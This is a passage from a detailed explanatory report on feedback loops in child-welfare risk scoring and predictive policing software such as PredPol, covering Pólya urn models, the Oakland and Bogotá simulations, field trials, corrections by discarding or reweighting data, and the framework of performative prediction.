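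Teams with the score investigated no more families than teams without it, and no more high-scoring families. They seem to have chosen better among families with similar scores. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when teams had the score, compared with 6% when teams didn't. The children whom teams with the score dismissed also went on to have fewer hospital visits related to harm. These teams' notes referred more often to custody, siblings and recent changes. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers from piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what was new in the call.

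If so, the Colorado result supports giving workers a summary of the past, but it provides little evidence about defaults like Allegheny's. Grimon and Mills estimate that requiring investigations of the highest-scoring families would have added little once workers had the tool. They also estimate that following the score alone would have meant investigating more Hispanic and low-income children than workers chose to investigate without the tool, which fits the findings of Cheng and colleagues.

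The results on race are much less certain. Without the score, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other low-scoring children, but the two rates were similar with it. The trial included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23.

### The missing test of retraining

None of these studies measures the effect of repeatedly refitting a model on cases that its earlier versions influenced. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's first evaluation covers only the original version. Rittenhouse and colleagues' data cover later versions too, but they estimate the effect of having the tool, not of updating it. They can't tell whether the gap in investigations partly reopened because of a new model, a change in screeners' habits, or something unrelated.

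A direct test would be to train one model on cases where workers saw a score and another on cases where they didn't, and compare the two models' scores for the same families. The Colorado trial created these two groups, but only about 2% of its children were removed from home. That is fewer than 100 removals across both groups, far too few to train either model well.

### Where agencies use such scores

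Child-welfare agencies in 20 states have used predictive tools since 2013, according to *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* (Eiermann, 2024). A 2021 American Civil Liberties Union survey, cited in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), found that 26 states had at least considered them. Oregon stopped using its screening algorithm after concerns about its effect on Black families, and California's state agency abandoned a planned tool partly for similar reasons. Rittenhouse and colleagues wrote in 2026 that such concerns had stalled the use of these tools and that Allegheny still faced widespread criticism.

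Many agencies use a score later than Allegheny does, after an investigation has begun. New York City's child-welfare agency developed one such tool, the Severe Harm Predictive Model, which estimates the risk of physical or sexual abuse over the next 18 months. Caseworkers and supervisors see which children it flags when they meet to decide what to do. The score can therefore affect how the agency handles a family it is already investigating, but not whether it opens an investigation.

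Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback, the most widely used tool of this kind, predicts whether the agency will confirm maltreatment again within 12 months. It can influence its own label more than Allegheny's tool can, because the staff who decide whether to confirm maltreatment may also see its flag.

Eiermann studied more than a million investigations in 121 counties across eight states that used tools at this stage. After agencies adopted them, confirmations of maltreatment fell by about 1% overall. They fell among Black and Hispanic children but rose among high-risk children, many of whom came from families on public assistance. The tools didn't reduce later confirmed maltreatment, though they were partly meant to. Since a confirmation is the agency's own finding, this could mean that as many children were harmed as before, or that fewer were and investigators caught a larger share of the cases.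 The effects also varied from county to county, so Allegheny's results are a poor guide to what to expect elsewhere.

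## Why can patrol software keep sending police to the same streets?

Allegheny County rebuilt its screening tool only every few years, so the effects of retraining are hard to see there. Patrol software can refit every night on records that include the previous day's patrols. This software does place-based predictive policing, which forecasts where crime will happen rather than who will commit it. PredPol is the best-known example, partly because its designers published the method. The company behind it renamed itself Geolitica in 2021, according to The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023).

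### How PredPol makes a forecast

An earthquake makes other earthquakes nearby more likely for a while. *Self-Exciting Point Process Modeling of Crime* (Mohler et al., 2011) found similar clustering among burglaries within 200 meters of each other and adapted a model from seismology that divides earthquakes into background events and aftershocks.

Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, describe the version that Los Angeles police used. It divides the map into boxes 150 meters on each side, about the size of a city block. The forecast rate of crime in a box at time t is

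λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)).

Here μ is the box's background rate, which is high if police recorded many crimes there over the past 365 days. The sum has one term for each earlier crime recorded in the box, where tᵢ is the time of crime i. θ is the average number of aftershock crimes that one crime sets off, and ω is how fast the effect fades.

In a box with a background rate of μ = 0.02 burglaries a day, θ = 0.3 and ω = 0.1, a new burglary adds 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 to the forecast, raising it from 0.02 to 0.05. The forecast falls to about 0.035 after a week and is almost back to 0.02 after a month. The burglary also raises the estimate of μ for as long as it stays in the 365-day window.

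At 4 a.m. each day, the software estimated these numbers again, ranked the boxes and put the top 20 on a map. Officers then spent their spare time in those boxes. The software mostly picked the same boxes from day to day. In one Los Angeles division, 97% of its boxes appeared again the next day, compared with only 27% of the boxes that a human analyst picked. After 30 days, 62% of the software's boxes were still there. Some blocks really do have more crime than others year after year, so this stability isn't evidence of a feedback loop.

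However, the formula has no term for what the police do. Mohler and colleagues acknowledge that it ignores the possibility that officers will interrupt a run of crimes. It also treats a crime as equally informative whether a victim phoned it in or an officer came across it on a patrol the software recommended. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) repeats an objection to the earthquake analogy: seismographs are everywhere, so scientists find earthquakes wherever they happen, but police officers aren't everywhere.

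*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) separates discovered incidents, which officers find because they were sent to a place, from reported incidents, which residents bring to the police. Only discovered incidents depend directly on where the software sends patrols.

### Drug records in Oakland

Police discover many drug offenses themselves, because a drug sale seldom has a victim who calls for help. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), the statistician Kristian Lum and the political scientist William Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on police records of drug crime from Oakland, California, to see how it would behave when its data depend heavily on patrols.

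They also needed an estimate of drug use that didn't come from the police. They took a synthetic population, a list of imaginary residents who match the city's census figures on traits such as age, race, income and location, and used a national health survey to estimate how likely each resident was to use illegal drugs. By this estimate, the rate of drug use was fairly even across Oakland. But areas around West Oakland and International Boulevard, where most residents were poor and not white, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city.

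Lum and Isaac had the algorithm make a forecast for each day of 2011. It mostly flagged places that were already overrepresented in the police records. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was similar in all three groups. This part of the study had no feedback loop, because the simulated patrols added nothing to the records, so the algorithm was reproducing a pattern already in them.

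In a second run, the researchers increased observed crimes in each targeted location by 20% and had the algorithm use the extra crimes in later forecasts. The gap between forecasts for targeted and untargeted places became wider than in the first run. The 20% is an assumption, so the run shows what would follow if extra patrols led to extra recorded crime, not how often they do. It also covers only a year, so we can't tell where the process would end.

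PredPol's makers responded to the study by saying they didn't forecast drug crime. A company representative told Mic, in *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that they left it out because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. In Los Angeles, the software used data on burglary, car theft and theft from cars. Oakland never became a real test either. The city budgeted $158,400 for PredPol, but its police department canceled the contract, according to The Appeal's *Setting the Record Straight on Predictive Policing and Race*.

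Critics also pointed out that people don't always use drugs where they live. *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by HRDAG, the research group where Lum worked, gives her reply that most drug use happens indoors, in homes or at social gatherings, and that about 65% of the incidents in the records concerned possession. Street dealing could still be concentrated in certain areas, which a survey of users wouldn't reveal, but the concentration would have to be extreme to explain a 200-fold gap. Lum's stronger reply is that the result of the second run doesn't depend on the survey, because even records that start out representative will become unrepresentative if patrols record crimes only where they go.

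### An urn with two neighborhoods

Ensign and colleagues worked out where such a loop would end, using a model simple enough to solve exactly. One officer covers two neighborhoods, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for each past discovery in A and a black ball for each past discovery in B. Every day goes like this:

1. The department draws a ball at random, notes its color and puts it back.
2. The officer patrols A if the ball was red and B if it was black.
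3. The officer discovers a crime with probability a in neighborhood A, or b in neighborhood B.
4. If there was a discovery, the department adds one more ball of the same color.

The share of red balls is therefore both the department's estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that A gets the next patrol. In the model, officers discover crime at each neighborhood's true rate and have no prejudice about whom to stop, an assumption that is generous to the police. Ensign and colleagues count the system as successful if each neighborhood's share of patrols matches its share of crime.

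If the two crime rates are equal, each neighborhood should get half of the patrols, but this version has no tendency to move toward half. It is a slowed-down Pólya urn, in which the share of red balls eventually settles at a random value. That value is drawn from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each color, every final share between 0% and 100% is equally likely, so there is a 40% chance that one of two identical neighborhoods will end up with more than 80% of the patrols.

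The more balls an urn starts with, the more its final mix depends on the starting mix rather than on chance. The two Oakland regions with the most drug incidents had 609 and 379 on record. If their true rates were the same, an urn with those starting numbers would almost certainly settle with the first region's share within a few percentage points of 62%. New discoveries would arrive, on average, in the same proportions as the old ones, so the data would always seem to confirm the original estimate, and the department would go on believing that the first region had more crime.

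The result is more extreme if the rates differ. Ensign and colleagues prove that the neighborhood with the higher rate ends up with 100% of the patrols, however small the difference. If patrols discover crime on 11% of visits to A and 10% of visits to B, A should get 11/21 of the patrols, or 52.4%, but its share keeps rising toward 100%.

The reason is that a neighborhood's discoveries depend on its crime rate and also on how many visits it gets. The odds that the next new ball is red are

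(red balls ÷ black balls) × (a ÷ b).

The correct odds would be a ÷ b alone. When the urn is evenly split, 52.4% of new balls are red, which is the right figure. But once those balls raise the urn's red share to 52.4%, A gets 52.4% of the visits, and 54.8% of new balls are red. At each point, the proportion of red is higher among the new balls than in the urn.

The proof relies on a general method from Renlund (2010), in *Generalized Pólya urns via stochastic approximation*. If x is the share of red balls, the direction in which it tends to move is given by

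f(x) = (a − b) × x × (1 − x).

When a is larger than b, the drift f(x) is positive for every share x between 0 and 1. The share can settle only where f(x) is zero, which is at 0 or 1, and the drift pushes it away from 0, so it goes to 1. It doesn't settle at the correct share of 52.4% because f(x) is still positive there.

Ensign and colleagues summarize the problem as police returning to the same neighborhoods "regardless of the true crime rate", which is slightly misleading when the rates are unequal. In their model, the neighborhood with more crime always eventually gets all the patrols, although initial records that wrongly show more crime elsewhere can delay this for a very long time.

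A stricter patrol rule can lock in the wrong neighborhood permanently. If the officer always goes to the neighborhood with more balls, and B starts with 12 while A starts with 10, B will get every patrol and every discovery. A's count will stay at 10, although A has more crime. PredPol's list of 20 boxes resembles this rule more than a random draw, since a box ranked 21st isn't on the map. PredPol's rankings can still change, because old crimes drop out of the data and residents report new ones.

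### How long the imbalance takes to grow

The theorem describes what happens after infinitely many patrols. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) includes a result that shows how quickly the urn approaches that limit. Once the numbers are large, the count of red balls grows in proportion to the count of black balls raised to the power a/b, which is 1.1 for rates of 11% and 10%. If the counts start equal and we ignore random variation, A's share grows as follows.

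| Growth in B's count | Growth in A's count | A's share of patrols |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 13 times | 56% |
| 100 times | 158 times | 61% |
| 1 million times | 4 million times | 80% |

If each neighborhood starts with 100 discoveries on record, reaching 61% would take about 242,000 visits. That would take a force making 100 visits a day between six and seven years, and reaching 80% would take it more than 100,000 years. So when crime rates are close, the error would be modest and grow slowly, and patrols would not suddenly concentrate in one neighborhood.

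Patrols concentrate in the higher-crime area much faster when the difference in crime rates is larger. If A has twice as much crime as B, A's count grows a hundredfold by the time B's has grown tenfold, and A gets 91% of the patrols instead of the correct 67%.

Luck also matters when the urn starts with only a few balls. *Almost sure and moment convergence for triangular Pólya urns* (Janson, 2024) shows that the slower color's count follows the power law only up to a random factor, which reflects the early draws. Two cities with the same crime rates could therefore look very different for a long time.

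Ensign and colleagues simulated the urn model using Lum and Isaac's data for two Oakland regions with 609 and 379 past incidents. They estimated that these regions had 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, so the first should get 56.7% of the patrols. Over 1,000 simulated days, the model converged on sending every patrol to the first region.

That is much faster than the power law would suggest, probably because the researchers gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing every day to imitate PredPol's limited memory. They report similar results without this feature, but by the power law, an urn that lost no balls would have reached only about 70% by day 1,000. Removing balls keeps the total small, so each new discovery has more influence on the next patrol. In this model, deleting old records can speed up the loop, even if a department does it to clear out old biases.

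The theorem is about urns, although *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* describes it as a finding about PredPol. Ensign and colleagues have only simulations for PredPol itself. They ran the software's published model 300 times for a simulated year, sending one patrol a day to one of two regions, chosen at random in proportion to the forecasts. The forecasts varied wildly from run to run and didn't settle at the correct shares. The model therefore failed to learn the crime rates, but its forecasts didn't move steadily toward 100% for one region, as the shares in the urn do. The speed of concentration also depends on the forecasting method, as *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) found for Baltimore.

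### Throwing away discoveries from busy streets

Ensign and colleagues propose a simple correction. When the officer discovers a crime, the department draws a second ball from the urn and adds a ball for the discovery only if the second ball is the other color. The department therefore discards a larger share of the discoveries from neighborhoods it patrols more often.

In a hypothetical city, neighborhoods A and B both have a 10% discovery rate, but A gets 900 of every 1,000 patrols and B gets 100. Officers make 90 discoveries in A and 10 in B. If the department keeps a tenth of the discoveries from A and nine tenths of those from B, it has 9 from each, and its records correctly show equal crime.

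This works for any split of patrols. If x is A's share, the chance on a given day of adding a red ball is x × a × (1 − x), and the chance of adding a black one is (1 − x) × b × x. Both contain x and (1 − x), so new balls arrive in the ratio of a to b. With rates of 11% and 10%, 52.4% of new balls are red, and the red share of the urn moves toward that figure and stays there.

In the Oakland simulations, the corrected urn approached the right share both for the top two regions and for a much more lopsided pair with 609 and 7 past incidents. The correction can be applied as a filter on the data that go into PredPol, so a police force could use it without access to the software's internals. With this filter, PredPol's forecasts fluctuated around the correct shares but were still noisy.

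The drawback is lost data. In the example above, the department discards 82 of its 100 discoveries. The department could instead keep all 100 and weight each one by 1 divided by the chance that its neighborhood is patrolled. The 90 discoveries in A would then count as 100, and so would the 10 in B. But each discovery in B would count ten times, so one or two chance discoveries there could noticeably change the estimate.

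Recovery can also be slow. If the urn starts with 609 red balls and 7 black ones, the chance of drawing red and then black is only about 1%, and so is the chance of drawing black and then red. Almost all early discoveries are discarded, and the old imbalance lasts until enough new balls are added or old ones are removed.

This kind of reweighting failed in the invented bail court because the judge acted on information that the data did not record. In the urn, the officer's destination is drawn at random with known odds, so the visited days are a fair sample of each neighborhood. If a sergeant overrides the draw after hearing about trouble on a street, the odds are no longer known and the reweighting can go wrong.

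The correction also needs overlap. If the department only ever patrols the top 20 boxes, it has no discoveries from the other boxes to keep or weight, so it would have to send some patrols to those boxes at random.

Even with random patrols, the correction recovers only the rate at which officers discover crime. If they search twice as many people per visit in A, the corrected urn will send about two thirds of patrols to A even when crime is equal. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may not work if discoveries don't track true crime rates. In the model, patrols also don't affect how much crime there is, but real patrols, including those in Mohler and colleagues' field trials, are meant to reduce it.

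### Why residents' reports weaken the loop

Residents can report a burglary in a neighborhood that no officer visited. These reports add balls of both colors every day, wherever police patrol, which pulls the urn back toward the true shares. The crimes that officers discover keep pushing it toward the neighborhood with more crime, and the urn settles where the two effects balance.

Ensign and colleagues give a formula for that point. If the crime rates are again 11% and 10%, and discoveries and reports both reflect them accurately, A's final share depends on how much weight reports get in the data.

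| Weight on reports | Weight on discoveries | A's final share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 52.4% (correct) |
| 50% | 50% | 53.6% |
| 10% | 90% | 62.4% |
| 1% | 99% | 91.0% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% |

Giving reports any weight prevents the winner-take-all result, and weighting them equally with discoveries nearly eliminates the error in this example. The error is larger when crime rates differ more. With equal weights and the estimated rates for the two busiest Oakland regions, the formula gives the first region 59.9% of the patrols instead of 56.7%. The error disappears only if the department ignores discoveries or corrects them as described above. The discard rule applies only to discoveries, because reports don't depend on where the officer went.

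This suggests that PredPol's usual inputs are much less prone to a runaway loop than Oakland's drug records. People whose cars are stolen generally have a reason to call the police, wherever the patrols are. But patrols can affect the records for these crimes too. In *The Logic of Data Bias and Its Impact on Place-Based Predictive Policing* (Brantingham, 2018), the anthropologist Jeffrey Brantingham, a co-founder of PredPol, lists four ways police learn of a burglary. Someone may call, or an officer may notice a broken window, catch the burglar in the act, or find stolen goods during an unrelated stop. The last three are more likely where there are more officers.

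Brantingham adds that prejudice can affect the records in either direction. An officer biased against a group may play down a burglary when the victim belongs to it, for example by recording it as vandalism or discouraging a formal report. The forecast for that street will then be too low, and the street will get too few patrols. When the suspect belongs to the group, the same officer may record a more serious crime than took place, which makes the forecast too high. Burglary records come mostly from contact with victims, and drug records mostly from contact with suspects, so we might expect the same neighborhood to get too little protection from burglars and too much drug enforcement.

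Residents' reports can also mislead without any feedback loop. If two neighborhoods have equal crime, but residents report 60% of it in one and 30% in the other, software that uses only reports will send two thirds of the patrols to the first. That error won't grow, but retraining won't correct it either, because people who don't call the police about a burglary leave no record of it.

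## Has the patrol feedback loop been seen in practice?

In a patrol feedback loop, officers go where software sends them, their patrols change how much crime is recorded there, and the software is retrained on those records. Field studies have observed parts of this loop in real police forces. The studies that follow the whole loop through months or years of retraining are simulations, in which researchers set how much crime a patrol will find.

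### Arrests in the Los Angeles trial

Los Angeles police tested PredPol against their own crime analysts in three divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, an analyst and the software separately chose 20 boxes on a map, and a random draw decided which map officers received. Officers didn't know whether the analyst or the software had made their map. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) used the trial's arrest records to check whether the software's maps led police to arrest a different mix of people than the analysts' maps did. Brantingham and Mohler disclose that they were co-founders and directors of PredPol.

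The comparison covers 249 days with the software's map and 261 days with an analyst's. The racial mix of arrests was similar under both. If the choice of map made no difference, chance would produce gaps at least as large as those observed about 70% of the time across whole divisions and about 40% inside the boxes.

Total arrests in each division stayed about the same or fell slightly, but arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on software days. The researchers attribute this to the software picking boxes with more crime. Arrests per crime were no higher there.

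| Division | Arrests per 100 crimes, analyst's boxes | Arrests per 100 crimes, software's boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 10.3 | 10.7 |

Only the Foothill difference is too large to put down to chance.

This is reasonable evidence that replacing the analysts with PredPol didn't change whom the police arrested. It can't show whether either method was fair. Suppose Black people commit 30% of the offenses in a division but make up 50% of arrests under both methods. The trial would find no difference between the methods despite this disparity. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the arrests themselves were biased. They also had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest.

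The trial was an even weaker test of retraining. The software and the analysts used the same division's crime records, and patrols based on either set of maps could add to those records. If the software's patrols distorted the data, the distortion could also reach the analysts' maps, and comparing the two would not reveal it. The trial also lasted only 172 days in Foothill, so even at the end, more than half of PredPol's 365 days of data came from before the trial.

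In the trial, at the average amount of patrol time, crime fell by 7.4% with the software's maps and 3.5% with the analysts'. Brantingham and colleagues say these estimates are too imprecise to conclude that the software's reduction was larger. However, CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website, presents the 7.4% as a statistically significant improvement over the analysts.

### What patrols did to the crime records

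*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023), a study of PredPol in ordinary use, comes closer to observing the loop. It examines a US jurisdiction of more than a million people. On November 20, 2019, the police there added home and business burglaries to the crimes used for their daytime forecasts. Officers began to receive a new list of boxes, but PredPol kept computing the old list in the background, so Jabri could compare boxes on the officers' maps with boxes of similar risk that the change had removed.

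Putting a box on the map reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 crimes per 1,000 boxes, with no sign that the crime had moved to surrounding boxes. Some evidence also suggested that recorded traffic incidents rose.

These effects would push a retrained model in opposite directions. A model trained on robberies and car thefts would lower its forecast for the places it had sent police, because fewer of those crimes would be recorded there. That works against a runaway loop. It can also make a dangerous block look safe because police are there, much as help from the agency could make a high-risk family look safe in Allegheny. A model trained on traffic incidents would raise its forecast and send officers back. Jabri concludes that the direction of the feedback depends on which crimes the model uses. The model in this jurisdiction used assaults, robberies, vehicle crimes and reports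 of gunfire, so the evidence points away from a runaway loop there.

Racial gaps in arrests nevertheless widened. For serious violent crimes, the gap widened because arrests of white people fell. For traffic incidents, it probably widened because arrests of Black people rose, although that evidence is weaker. The Los Angeles study compared two ways of choosing boxes, while Jabri compared boxes with and without the extra patrols. Both findings can be right if extra patrols widen the gap no matter who chooses the boxes.

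### Software that learns from victims

Defenders of these systems say their critics used the wrong data in their simulations. PredPol has said it leaves out drug offenses, traffic citations and arrests. Azavea, which created the rival product HunchLab, has said its models predict property and violent crimes from victims' reports.

That is a strong reply to the Oakland drug simulation, because police records of most other crimes depend much less on patrols. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites estimates that victims and witnesses report about 80% of the crimes that come to police attention, and police at the scene discover about 6%. Patrols may also lead to very few arrests. In a Pittsburgh trial of hot-spot policing, which sends extra patrols to small, high-crime areas, officers made four arrests in 20,000 patrols.

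The companies' replies and the Pittsburgh figure both appear in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021), which also tests whether victims' reports are a safe alternative. The test is a simulation based on a 2014 survey of about 10,000 people in Bogotá, Colombia. Respondents were asked whether they had been victims of a crime that year and whether they had told the police. Across the city's 19 urban districts, the share of people who had been victims ranged from 5% to 18%, and the share of victims who had reported the crime ranged from 13% to 33%.

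The researchers generated about six years of artificial crimes to match these rates, then deleted the unreported ones. They trained a model much like PredPol's on the reported crimes and had it choose 50 hot spots a day, each one kilometer square.

| District | Victims per 1,000 residents | Victims who reported, per 1,000 residents | Predicted hot spots as a share of the true number |
|---|---|---|---|
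| Usaquén | 180 | 23 | 20% |
| Kennedy | 130 | 36 | 126% |

Usaquén had the highest rate of victims in the city, but the model found only a fifth of its hot spots because so few victims there went to the police. When the researchers trained the same model on all crimes, including unreported ones, it predicted about the right number of hot spots in each district. A simple moving average of past crimes made similar errors, so the errors came mainly from the data.

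Akpinar and colleagues also tried dividing each forecast by the district's reporting rate. This brought the number of hot spots in each district closer to the truth, but the predicted hot spots were often still in the wrong squares. The correction raises the forecast for every square in a district by the same factor, so it can't show where in the district the unreported crimes took place.

The error arises in this simulation even though patrols never affect the records, so excluding arrests doesn't remove it. The direction of the error will vary from city to city. The Markup cites a 2012 federal report that Black, Latino and lower-income victims in the United States were more likely to report crimes than white and higher-income victims. The higher reporting rates could draw patrols toward those victims' neighborhoods. The studies that Akpinar and colleagues review are less consistent about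 poor neighborhoods, linking disadvantage to the reporting of simple assaults but not of robberies or aggravated assaults.

### Three forecasting methods in Baltimore

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) adds patrols that discover crime and compares PredPol with the simpler maps that police used before it. These maps use kernel density estimation, which places a small smooth hill at the site of each past crime and adds up the hills. One version uses a month of records, as hot-spot policing often does, and the other uses a year, to match PredPol.

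The simulation took Baltimore's real crime records and treated them as a complete list of the city's crimes. Each simulated day, a method assigned officers to neighborhoods. One officer had a 50% chance of detecting any given crime in the neighborhood, two officers had a 75% chance, and so on. The detected crimes went into the data for the next day's forecast. The researchers ran this for 300 days from January 1, 2019, repeating each run 20 times. Their eight scenarios combined three choices:

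- 40 officers or 400
- all crimes or only aggravated assaults
- detected crimes alone, or with a random 40% of all crimes added as residents' reports

They measured accuracy as the share of crimes that officers detected, and fairness in four ways. Two measures compared Black and white neighborhoods, one by their average share of officers and the other by officers relative to crime. The other two used the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality, to measure how unevenly the same two quantities were spread across individual neighborhoods. Officers relative to crime is the more useful comparison, because neighborhoods with more crime may need more police.

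Averaged over the 300 days, PredPol was the most accurate method in seven of the eight scenarios and the fairest in five or six, depending on the measure. But it also deteriorated in more scenarios than any other method.

| Scenarios (out of 8) in which the gap grew | PredPol | One-month density map | One-year density map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between individual neighborhoods, on both measures | 8 | 6 | 3 |
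| Between Black and white neighborhoods, officers relative to crime | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Between Black and white neighborhoods, share of officers | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Gaps between individual neighborhoods grew in 17 of the 24 combinations of method and scenario. The one-year density map changed most slowly on these measures in six of the eight scenarios, and by the last day it was the most accurate method in six. PredPol might have lost its advantage in a longer run.

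The racial gaps grew in only half of the cases, and not always in the direction that the Oakland study would suggest. Patrols shifted toward Black neighborhoods when PredPol used aggravated assaults, but toward white neighborhoods in most scenarios when it used all crimes. In some scenarios the gap shrank because patrols were moving toward the group that had started with fewer police. The researchers suspect that the gap would have reopened in the opposite direction if they had continued, but they stopped at 300 days because changes in the city's real crime pattern were making the trends harder to interpret.

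The same difficulty affects the 300 days they did run. There was no comparison run in which patrols had no effect on the records, so some of the trends may come from real shifts in crime. The methods also began with a complete record of past crimes but then received only part of each new day's, so some of the early deterioration may reflect this loss of information. The study is better evidence that forecasting methods respond differently to partial data than of how fast a loop would grow in Baltimore.

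### How much crime simulated patrols find

Two other simulations produced larger effects. In *Bias in Algorithms* (2022), the European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) simulated a city with two neighborhoods that had the same crime rate, but one started with 80% of the patrols. A police visit made officers five times as likely to detect a crime. When the police sent patrols in proportion to recorded crime, the 80% share persisted, much as it would in an urn with many balls. When they used naive Bayes, a basic machine-learning method, that neighborhood had every patrol after about 40 weeks.

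Even when patrols were split equally at the start, naive Bayes eventually sent them all to one neighborhood. In ten simulation runs, each of the two neighborhoods ended up with all the patrols five times, after anywhere from 75 weeks to more than 400. FRA attributes this to machine learning responding too strongly to small differences in its data. It also accepts, in a passage quoted by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, that a simple simulation "cannot reflect reality and all its complexities".

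In *FairSense*, She, Biswas and colleagues (2025) added discoveries by patrols to the Bogotá simulation and tried 105 combinations of settings to find out which assumptions matter most. A score for how unequally the software treated districts rose from an average of 0.7% at the start to 21.5% at the end. The share of crimes discovered outside hot spots explained 69% of the variation in how unfair the system became, and the share discovered inside them explained about 5%. Part of this difference arises because the researchers varied the first share from 20% to 50% but the second only from 80% to 100%. Still, the result fits the urn model, in which information from places without patrols weakens the loop. However, the fairer settings led to fewer discovered crimes overall.

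| Simulation | Effect of patrols on the records | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Akpinar and colleagues | None | Wrong hot spots from the start |
| *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* | Each officer has a 50% chance of detecting each crime in the neighborhood | Gaps between neighborhoods grow in most cases, racial gaps in half |
| FRA | A visit makes detection five times as likely | All patrols go to one neighborhood under naive Bayes |
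| She and colleagues | Police learn of 80–100% of crimes near hot spots and 20–50% elsewhere | Gaps between districts grow on average |

The Baltimore and FairSense figures look far too high for the burglaries and car thefts that PredPol mostly predicted. An officer who drives past a house for a few minutes is unlikely to find half of the neighborhood's burglaries, and officers at the scene discover only about 6% of the crimes that police learn about. The assumptions are more plausible for drug sales and traffic offenses, which officers can find by looking. None of the three simulations with feedback lets patrols prevent crime, although Jabri found that patrols did prevent it. She and her colleagues say they haven't checked their results against the real world, and that doing so by running a real system under every setting would be ethically questionable.

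### Forecasts that officers ignored

Police may also not act on the software's forecasts. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) examined 23,760 forecasts that PredPol made for Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018. Officers visited the predicted area during the forecast period in only 129 cases, and the department said those visits were coincidences, so a feedback loop could hardly have formed there. In 11 other departments, The Markup found that arrest rates in the predicted areas were the same whether or not the software had forecast a crime that day.

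Plainfield offered an unusual chance to check the forecasts' accuracy, because patrols had almost no opportunity to prevent the predicted crimes. The Markup excluded the boxes that patrols had visited, then counted a forecast as correct if someone reported the predicted type of crime in roughly the predicted box during the predicted shift, which lasted more than 11 hours. By this standard, 0.6% of robbery or aggravated assault forecasts and 0.1% of burglary forecasts were correct.

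These figures make the software look worse than it was. Plainfield had only 336 reported crimes of the predicted types in the period, so if each had matched exactly one forecast, the success rate would have been only 1.4%. The share of crimes the software predicted is more informative, at 34 out of 336, or 10%. That is still poor for a system that issued 80 forecasts a day, and The Markup judged it only slightly better than throwing darts at a map. But the analysis doesn't compare the software with a plain list of the city's busiest blocks, so it can't show whether PredPol's formula added anything. In Los Angeles, according to Brantingham and colleagues, the software predicted about twice as much crime as the analysts did.

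An earlier investigation by The Markup covered 38 jurisdictions and found that the software disproportionately sent officers to neighborhoods with more Black, Latino and low-income residents. This is evidence of unequal targeting, but it doesn't show that a feedback loop was the cause. Differences in crime or in how often residents report crime could also produce this pattern.

### Who uses patrol forecasts

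Geolitica, formerly PredPol, was due to close at the end of 2023. The Markup reported that SoundThinking, formerly ShotSpotter, had hired Geolitica's engineers and was moving its customers to SoundThinking's own patrol product, Resource Router. SoundThinking said it had not bought Geolitica's prediction code, but it had acquired HunchLab in 2018.

Some departments had lost interest before then. Plainfield dropped the software, and so did Elgin, Illinois, whose police chief wrote that officers thought they could make similar predictions from experience. San Ramon, California, bought Geolitica's cheapest package, which didn't include automated forecasts. Both companies also advertised elements of risk terrain modeling, which relates crime to features of a place, such as vacant lots. Community groups in Newark, New Jersey, used this kind of analysis to decide which lots to turn into well-lit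 green spaces, a way to act on a forecast without sending a patrol.

Other police forces have continued to use predictive tools. Baltimore's began around 2018, and the 2026 simulation study treats their use there as ongoing. In 2022, FRA reported that the Netherlands was using a system called CAS nationwide to rate the crime risk of 125-meter squares. Police in Germany, Austria and Switzerland were using Precobs, which looks for signs of professional burglars who may strike again nearby. FRA also found that trade secrecy and police confidentiality keep outsiders from learning much about what data such systems use or how officers use the forecasts.

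## When does repeated retraining settle?

The Oakland and Baltimore simulations were too short to show where retraining would eventually lead. Mathematicians can work this out for simplified institutions by specifying how each model changes the data and following the process for as long as they like. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) sets out the framework that most of this work uses. In this framework, a prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it is supposed to predict, as when a crime forecast attracts patrols that deter the crime.

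### Stable and optimal models

θ stands for a model's parameters, the numbers developers fit to data, such as the weights on age and past arrests. Z is one record, with the facts of a case and its label. The loss ℓ(Z; θ) measures how badly the model predicts that record, and E means an average over many records. Ordinary machine learning assumes the records come from a fixed population, but here the population depends on which model is in use.

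| Term | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution map | D(θ) | The population data that result from deploying model θ |
| Performative risk | PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z from D(θ) | The model's average error on the data that its own deployment produces |
| Retraining | θₜ₊₁ minimizes E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z from D(θₜ) | Each new model is the best fit to the data that the last one produced |
| Performatively stable model, θₛ | θₛ minimizes E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z from D(θₛ) | Retraining on its own data would leave the model unchanged |
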